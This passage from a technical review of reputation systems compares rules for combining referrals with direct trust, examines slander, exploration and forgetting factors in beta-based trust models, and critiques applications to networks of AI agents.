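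|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 95 | 13 |
| Online learning | 78 | 42 |
| Fixed average | 77 | 38 |
| ACT's learned weights | 76 | 48 |
| Direct trust as one more referrer | 62 | 12 |

The exponential rule has the best record. Some of the results in both columns are probably due to chance, because 224 tests at the 95% level would produce about 11 false positives even if the rule had no effect. The improvements include large gains for MET and ACT, which started out weaker than ITEA. With exponential weighting, ACT nearly caught up with ITEA. In comparisons among the four methods using this rule, ITEA had 38 significant wins and 5 losses, and ACT had 30 wins and 3 losses.

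Parhizkar and colleagues tested TRAVOS's stopping rule less completely. Their version gave direct trust the same fixed weight as each referrer until confidence in direct trust was high enough, whereas Teacy's client adds counts. None of the rules they tested simply added discounted counts, so the comparison doesn't show whether exponential weighting is better than simple addition.

### Why slander survived

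When 80% of referrers condemned only the good providers, the exponential rule reduced ITEA's failure rate only from 0.551 to 0.506, still more than twice the rate for direct trust alone. As in the earlier tests of ITEA, the likely reason is that the client never tries the slandered providers, so adding direct trust can't help.

In a simplified case, suppose every referrer has had ten transactions with each provider, and the results match the provider's true rate. For a provider with a rate of 0.9, an honest referrer's record of (9, 1) gives a mean of 0.83, while a slanderer's report of (0, 10) gives 0.08. For a mediocre provider with a rate of 0.4, everyone reports (4, 6), which gives 0.42. If 80% of referrers are slanderers, the average for the good provider is 0.23, so the client chooses the mediocre one.

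Direct experience then confirms that the mediocre provider's rate is about 0.4. Its combined trust stays near 0.42, well above 0.23. The client still hasn't tried the good provider, so n is zero and the exponential rule gives the slander a weight of 1. ITEA can't correct this either, because it updates its weights for a provider only after the client deals with that provider.

This explanation predicts that the failure rate should start to rise when slanderers exceed about 56% of referrers, because the good provider's average falls below 0.42 only beyond that point. The simulation results roughly match this prediction. ITEA's failure rate without direct trust was 0.148 with 40% slanderers, 0.214 with 60% and 0.551 with 80%.

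The weighting rules provide another test. An untried provider has a direct trust of 0.5, from the uniform prior. A rule that gives this value substantial weight makes a slandered provider look better than its reports, so the client is more likely to try it. If the explanation is right, such rules should do better here:

| Rule, with 80% slanderers | Initial weight on direct trust | ITEA's failure rate |
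|---|---|---|
| Referrals only | 0 | 0.551 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.506 |
| Direct trust as one more referrer | 0.09 | 0.521 |
| Online learning | 0.50 | 0.304 |
| Fixed average | 0.50 | 0.299 |
| ACT's learned weights | 0.50 | 0.264 |
| Direct trust only | 1 | 0.232 |

In the simplified case, a fixed average raises the good provider's combined trust from 0.23 to 0.37. A record of (1, 4) with the mediocre provider would then lower that provider's combined trust to 0.35, and the client would switch to the good provider. Under the exponential rule, the same record would leave the mediocre provider at 0.37, still well above the good provider's 0.23.

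False praise leads the client to try the provider, and direct experience then corrects it. When 80% of referrers praised only the bad providers, ITEA with exponential weighting scored 0.155. The client tried them, had bad transactions and stopped using them.

### The cost of never exploring

The client's policy of always choosing the top-rated provider also explains much of the 0.232 score for direct trust alone. Every provider starts at 0.5, and the client stays with one only while its good outcomes outnumber its bad ones. For a provider whose rate p is above one half, the chance that the first transaction goes well and good outcomes always stay ahead of bad ones is 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for a rate of 0.9 and still 0.2 for a rate of 0.6. A client that settles on the first provider whose good outcomes stay ahead would fail about 20% of the time, and the failures before it settles add a few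 percentage points. The score therefore reflects the client stopping its search too early more than it reflects how useful direct experience could be.

The client must choose between *exploitation*, dealing with the provider that looks best now, and *exploration*, trying another to learn more about it. It can explore easily by picking a provider at random in, say, one transaction out of twenty. With ten providers, it would pick each one this way about once in 200 transactions. In the simplified case, ITEA with exponential weighting would need three good transactions in a row with the slandered provider before combined trust in that provider passed 0.42. That would typically take about 600 transactions, so random exploration would help only slowly.

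Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008) treat choosing a provider as a sequential decision problem in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*. They formulate the optimal Bayesian solution and approximate it using the *expected value of perfect information*, the average gain from learning something that could change the client's decision. A provider is worth trying if it might turn out much better than the current favourite, even if its expected performance is lower.

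How the client combines conflicting reports therefore affects whether it explores. In the simplified case, adding the ten reports about the good provider gives counts of (18, 82). The mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the client would be almost certain that the provider is bad and see no reason to try it.

Suppose the client instead considers each of the ten reports equally likely to be the accurate one. The provider's rate then has a one-in-five chance of being around 0.83, compared with 0.42 for the current favourite. Knowing the true rate would gain the client about 0.2 × (0.83 − 0.42), or 0.08 of a success, on each later transaction. Each trial loses about 0.42 − 0.23, or 0.19 of a success. Even if the client needed ten trials to learn the rate, it would make up the loss in fewer than 25 further transactions.

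ACT explores by looking for new referrers, but it always deals with the provider that has the highest combined trust. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (2025) considers a related choice, in which an agent learns alongside an expert and uses the value of the expert's data to decide when to learn from it. Parhizkar and colleagues did not test a client that explores providers, or a referral weight that starts at one half and then falls exponentially. Such a weight might avoid the worst of the slander problem without the long-term drawback of a fixed average.

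Exploration is less attractive when a single failure would do serious harm, or when the client expects to make only a few more transactions. The 2020 simulations ran for at least 500 transactions, mostly with a favourite provider, which left clients plenty of time to benefit from exploring. They also kept every provider's rate constant, so a client never had to retry a rejected provider to see whether it had improved.

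### A fixed mix in a network of AI agents

Fixed weights are still in use. *Deliberative Curation* proposes a system in which AI agents vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. The weight of agent i's vote is

$$w_i=\gamma r_i+(1-\gamma)t_i,$$

where r is a local reputation, t is a network-wide reputation and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The local reputation is the mean of a beta distribution. It rises when the knowledge base accepts the agent's contributions or when its vote matches the final decision, and falls when the opposite happens.

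The EigenTrust algorithm computes the network-wide reputation, giving more weight to positive ratings from trusted agents. Each agent divides its trust among those it has worked with successfully, and the algorithm repeatedly passes trust from agent to agent until the values settle. A small share of trust always returns to a set of agents that administrators trust in advance.

This differs from the client's problem in the running example because the local reputation is a shared score attached to every agent's vote, while direct trust belongs to one client. Both reputations also draw on the same reviews, so combining them doesn't add independent evidence the way a referral can.

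The formula may also give the network-wide reputation much less influence than γ suggests. EigenTrust's values sum to 1 across the network, so with 100 agents the average is 0.01, while a typical local reputation is 0.5 or more. If γ is one half, an agent with ten times the average network-wide trust gains only 0.045 in voting weight over an average agent. The published formula doesn't rescale the values to correct for this.

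*Deliberative Curation* tests the system in a simulation with 100 scripted agents of seven types, including honest, lazy and malicious ones. Each run had 1,000 proposed items, with five reviewers for each, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The measure was the share of accepted items that were good:

| System | 40% honest agents | 25% honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
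| Full system without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full system with votes visible to other reviewers | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation weighting helped more when fewer agents were honest, though hiding votes until the end helped more than reputation weighting in both cases. The simulation removed local and network-wide reputation together, and the paper gives no value for γ, so the results don't show whether combining the two is better than using either alone. Both reputations also depend on agreement with the weighted majority, so an honest agent can lose influence by correctly disagreeing. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that its argument for why honest agents gain influence assumes they already hold most of the voting weight.

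A second test used 1,670 notes and 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. The reputation-weighted system reached the same decision as Community Notes 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a simple majority. It agreed with Community Notes more often than the majority did on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% vs. 98.0%, a difference of about three notes), but less often on notes with more than 200 (95.0% vs. 98.2%, about seven notes). If the pattern is real, reputation should count for less when the item itself has many ratings, but the fixed formula does not adjust for this.

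## Forgetting old evidence when agents change

A client that computes trust from its total counts of successes and failures is slow to notice when a provider gets worse, because an old success counts as much as the latest failure. Suppose a seller delivers its first hundred orders and then stops delivering. The client's trust is 0.99 when deliveries stop, is still 0.90 after ten missing parcels, and falls to 0.50 only after a hundred.

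### The retention factor

The client can apply the retention factor λ to a provider's record just as it does to a referrer's, shrinking the old counts before it adds the new ones:

$$r\leftarrow\lambda r+r_{\text{new}},\qquad s\leftarrow\lambda s+s_{\text{new}}.$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of a provider whose record is (40, 10) in one period and (25, 25) in the next. With λ = 1, the client keeps all the evidence and gets (65, 35), a mean of 0.65. With λ = 0.5, it gets (45, 30), a mean of 0.60. With λ = 0, it keeps only the latest period, which has a mean of 0.50.

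Jøsang and Ismail built this factor into the Beta Reputation System. They first weight each rating by λ raised to the power of its age, which would require storing every rating. The update above gives the same totals but requires storing only two numbers.

If the client in the parcel example applies λ = 0.9 at every transaction, its trust falls below one half after seven missing parcels instead of a hundred. The order of events also matters. With one good transaction and four bad ones, the estimate is 0.27 if the good one came first and 0.33 if it came last. Without forgetting, it is 0.29 in either order.

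### A ceiling on evidence

Forgetting also limits how much the client can ever know. With one transaction per step, the two counts after n steps add up to

$$1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^{n-1}=\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}<\frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.9 the total never exceeds 10, and at λ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put the first limit at eight transactions, but their formula gives ten.) At λ = 0.9, Jøsang's certainty therefore stops growing at 10/12, or 0.83, and trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12, even for a provider that has never failed. If a provider's rate is constant at one half, the client's estimate keeps fluctuating around that rate with a standard deviation of about 0.10, however many transactions they have.

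The ceiling can also stop the weight of referrals from shrinking as the client gains experience. If the client forgets its own transactions at λ = 0.9 but keeps a report of ten transactions at full strength, the report's share of the evidence never falls below half. A report of a hundred transactions outweighs the client's record by at least ten to one. A client that forgets its own evidence therefore has to reduce the weight of reports over time as well.

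### Negotiating language models

Trust has this kind of ceiling in the negotiation experiments that Sarker and colleagues published in October 2026. A language model reviews each game and counts good and bad events. For example, it counts an event as good if a party accepts an offer that meets the conditions it had stated, and as bad if a party demands an option, rejects it when offered and then demands it again. Ordinary code then scales the counts so that each game adds at most one transaction's worth of evidence, multiplies the old evidence by 0.9 and takes the beta mean. Trust therefore stays between 1/12 and 11/12, and a party with only good events in all 20 games would reach only 0.91.

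In practice, trust stayed well inside those limits. It averaged 0.75 to 0.80 for honest parties and 0.42 to 0.51 for the saboteur, because the models reported much less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about everyone else.

Sarker and colleagues compared this method with two that let the model set trust itself. In one, the model scored each party on five prescribed measures, and in the other it chose its own criteria. Both then took 70% of the old trust value and 30% of the new score. The researchers counted a detection when an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than any other party. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers among the four honest parties, the results were:

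| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores five prescribed measures | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Model chooses its own criteria | 98% | 75–89% |
| Model counts, code computes beta trust | 90–95% | 90–95% |

(The last row gives one range for both models.) The beta rule was consistent across these two models, but not across all models. With Grok's reasoning mode switched off, the beta rule detected the saboteur only 74% to 82% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% when the model chose its own criteria. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who does the arithmetic, because the methods also forget at different speeds. A new game always has a weight of 0.3 in the two model-set scores, while under the beta rule its weight starts at 1/3 and falls toward 1/12.

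Instructions on how to use the scores mattered most in a second setting, with only one hard bargainer. Grok agents there reached agreement in 45.5% of games without trust scores, 35.5% with beta scores alone, and 68.5% with beta scores and instructions. The rate was also 68.5% when the model set trust by its own criteria. With the same instructions but every score fixed at 0.5, agents reached agreement in only 49.0% of games, so the scores did contribute. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents with instructions the scores that agents without instructions had formed, agreement reached 66.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from better use of trust. A deal could survive one rejection, but hard bargainers often voted no alongside the saboteur and rarely noticed that this made their own vote decisive. Gemini agents gained much less from the instructions.

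The study also recomputed beta trust from the same evidence with other retention factors. Detection was 86.5% at 0.5, 89.8% at 0.7, 91.0% at 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. The low figure at 0.5 fits the fact that retained evidence cannot exceed two games' worth at that setting. However, the saboteur had the same role in all 20 games, so the test measures how much forgetting hurts detection but provides little information about its benefit.

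### When forgetting helps

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone measured the benefit mathematically. They model the provider as a *hidden Markov model*. The provider has several modes, each with its own rate of good outcomes, and switches between them at random with fixed probabilities. The client sees the outcomes but not the mode. The error is

$$E\big[(\hat p-\sigma)^2\big],$$

where σ is the true probability that the next transaction will be good, given the provider's current mode, and p̂ is the client's beta estimate with forgetting. They derive an exact formula for this error after a long history.

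Their example has four modes, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. After each transaction the provider stays in its mode with a fixed probability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three with equal chance. Their formula gives these errors:

| Chance of staying in the same mode | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ close to 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0 | close to 1 |
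| 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.109 | about 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.141 | about 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.145 | about 0.95 |

In the first row, the current mode doesn't help predict the next one. The next transaction always has a 50% chance of going well, so a single rate fully describes the provider, and forgetting only discards useful evidence. ElSalamouny and colleagues find that keeping all evidence is best whenever the chance of staying in the same mode is below one half.

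In the other rows, a client that forgets almost nothing does no better than one that always predicts 0.5, because its record averages over all four modes. Forgetting helps more when the modes last longer. With the best forgetting factor, the typical error in the estimated probability is 0.19 when the provider stays in a mode for ten transactions on average, and about 0.08 when it stays for a thousand.

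The choice of λ matters most for stable providers. As λ approaches 1, the error vanishes if a provider never changes, but becomes the worst in the table if it changes once in a thousand transactions. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggested λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays the same, but gave no way to estimate m. The rule can do badly even when the average m is known. If a provider changes its behaviour every hundred transactions on average, the rule gives λ = 0.99, and the error is almost four times what it would be at 0.87, because the client keeps counting old evidence for too long after each change.

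ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer to fit the hidden Markov model itself. A client would then have to estimate the modes and the switching probabilities, which is infeasible with five transactions and difficult even with fifty. Their analysis also assumes that providers switch modes at random, so it doesn't cover a provider that waits until its reputation is high before cheating.

### Trust in history

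Wang and colleagues try to have the client learn the retention factor. They treat the client's own past record of the provider as a report from an imaginary referrer, which they call a ghost. After each new batch of transactions, the client scores that report with Average, their accuracy rule, and uses the resulting trust in the ghost as the retention factor.

The ghost has its own counts, (r_H, s_H), which start at (0.9, 0.1). Let q be the accuracy score, and let c and c′ be the certainties of the new batch and the old record. The update is

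$$r_H\leftarrow r_H+cc'q,\qquad s_H\leftarrow s_H+cc'(1-q),\qquad \lambda=\frac{r_H}{r_H+s_H}.$$

The client then multiplies the old record by λ and adds the new batch.

The paper's printed formulas differ from those above. Its general update keeps a share 1 − β of the old counts, but in its experiments the paper multiplies old counts by β while describing β = 0 as no discounting. The printed algorithm for trust in history also adds 1 − q to the good count and q to the bad one, which would lower trust in an accurate history. The formulas above follow the paper's text, which says that trust in history should rise when new behaviour matches the old.

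In the earlier example, (40, 10) is followed by (25, 25). The predicted rate from the old record is about 0.8 and the rate in the new batch is 0.5, so q is 0.71. The certainties are 0.73 and 0.68, the ghost's counts become about (1.25, 0.25), and λ falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The client then has roughly (58, 33) and an estimate of 0.63, which is closer to the estimate with full retention than to the one with λ = 0.5.

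The formulas react slowly after a long stable period because the client never forgets anything about the ghost. After a provider has delivered 50 perfect batches of 50 transactions each, the ghost has a long record of its own, and a completely bad batch lowers λ only from about 0.995 to 0.975. A fraudster who first builds up a good name would produce this pattern. The client could apply forgetting to the ghost's counts as well, but someone would then have to choose a forgetting factor.

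Wang and colleagues tested the method on providers that followed the same six behaviour patterns they had used for referrers, with 50 transactions per batch. Strong forgetting gave the best predictions for providers that turned bad halfway or drifted gradually, but it left little evidence, so certainty was low. Keeping the whole record worked best for random providers. No method could predict a provider that alternated every two steps. A client that remembers only the last batch is right half the time and completely wrong the other half, while one that remembers everything predicts 0.5 and is always off by 0.5. Trust in history did at least lower the client's certainty about such providers, which is a useful warning.

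Its clearest advantage was on providers that were good in 90% of batches, where it beat every fixed factor. But performance was measured by average absolute error, which can be lower for a less accurate probability. Each batch in this pattern is either all good or all bad, so a client that always forecasts the true long-run rate, 0.9, has an average error of 0.18, while one that always forecasts 1 has an average error of 0.10. A lower error here may not mean a better estimate of the provider's rate.

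### The Amazon test

The only test on real data used five Amazon sellers with 60, 107, 180, 235 and 452 ratings. Wang and colleagues collected the ratings by hand, rescaled them from one-to-five stars to a 0-to-1 scale, and predicted each one from the earlier ones. The best fixed retention factor, 0.82, had an average error of 0.35, compared with 0.34 for trust in history.

The comparison favored the fixed factor, because the researchers found 0.82 by trying every value on the same ratings they used to measure the error. A real client would have to choose the factor in advance and would probably do worse, so a method that matches this result without tuning has some value.

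However, the difference of 0.01 equals 0.04 of a star. The paper gives no margin of error and no results for individual sellers, and one seller supplied 44% of the ratings. In Wang and Singh's earlier test, also on five Amazon sellers, the plain average of past ratings had an error of 0.33, lower than either figure here. If the two tests used different sellers, the choice of sellers matters more than the choice of method, and if they used the same ones, the results are hard to reconcile. The test is reasonable evidence that a client can do without hand-tuning on data like these, but it doesn't show that trust in history predicts better. It also doesn't show how well the method handles a sudden change, since nobody checked whether any of the five sellers had one.

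### Forgetting while nothing happens

A discount factor applied at each transaction doesn't reduce the weight of old evidence while the client is away. Cairn, a service where AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another, instead discounts evidence as time passes, halving its weight every three days (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*). The maximum total weight of the evidence then depends on how often ratings arrive. It is about 5 ratings' worth at one rating a day and about 44 at ten a day.

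Cairn shrinks only the counts and keeps the uniform prior fixed, so the score of an unused agent drifts back toward 0.5. *Deliberative Curation* shrinks both parameters of the beta distribution, including the prior, which preserves the mean. If half the evidence in a record of (8, 2) fades, the first method lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.71, while the second keeps it at 0.75 but with less certainty. The first seems better when behaviour can change, because an agent that was excellent a year ago is now more like an average agent than it was. The second method also produces a distribution with peaks at 0 and 1 if both parameters fall below 1, which treats the agent as likely to be either almost perfect or almost useless.

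Discounting ratings by age gives another chance to providers that are still bad as well as to those that have improved. In Cairn, twenty completely negative ratings would give a score of 0.10. After twelve days without further ratings, they would count for little more than one, and the score would rise to 0.44. In simulations, Chard and colleagues found that Cairn caught 95% of agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. Those agents lost most of their traffic, were used again as the evidence against them decayed, and failed again before Cairn flagged them again. A provider that has fixed its problems needs this second chance, but when one that hasn't returns to use, someone has a bad transaction.

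*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that an agent can take advantage of forgetting by repeatedly building up a reputation and then exploiting it. It recommends keeping the history of scores and comparing short-term with long-term behaviour. A client could do this with little overhead by keeping two pairs of counts, one with strong forgetting and one with none, and treating a large gap between them as a warning.

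The company behind an AI agent may replace its language model overnight without changing the agent's name or description. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a version change should expire the earlier evidence and force new checks. If the client can detect the change, this is better than gradual forgetting because it discards the old record at once and keeps everything learned since. But a new version will often resemble the old one, so expiring all the evidence may discard too much.

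### Honest reports that are out of date

A client may blame an honest referrer when the provider has got worse since the referrer dealt with it, and the mixture calculation shows how large this mistake can be. There, the client's (1, 4) cut the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.16. Now add a 20% chance that the provider has changed since the referrer dealt with it, and that its new rate could be anything. The three explanations for the conflict have these weights:

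$$\begin{aligned}\text{honest, no change: }&0.4\times0.00618\approx0.0025\\ \text{honest, out of date: }&0.1\times0.03333\approx0.0033\\ \text{random report: }&0.5\times0.03333\approx0.0167\end{aligned}$$

The probability of honesty is the first two divided by the total, or 0.26 instead of 0.16. It would be 0.37 with an even chance of change. The estimate for the provider only falls from 0.33 to 0.32, because an outdated report is no more informative about the provider's present rate than a random one. The possibility that a report is outdated therefore matters mainly when the client decides whether to believe this referrer about other providers.

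Dated transactions would help separate the explanations and let the client age a report by the same rule as its own record. Under a three-day half-life, a six-day-old report of (8, 2) shrinks to (2, 0.5), and adding the client's fresh (1, 4) gives an estimate of 0.42. To judge the referrer, the client should compare transactions from the same period, as Zhang and Cohen's method does with ratings, although a lying referrer can invent dates as easily as counts.

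The referrer should also report its raw counts. If it has had a hundred good transactions and applies a retention factor of 0.9, it will report roughly (10, 0), which the client can't distinguish from a short record. If the client then ages the report again, it discounts the same transactions twice.

The client's own record may be the outdated one. If its five transactions are a year old and the referrer's ten are from last week, the provider may have improved in between. The client should discount its own counts for age before comparing them with the report, and should wait for new transactions before lowering its trust in the referrer.
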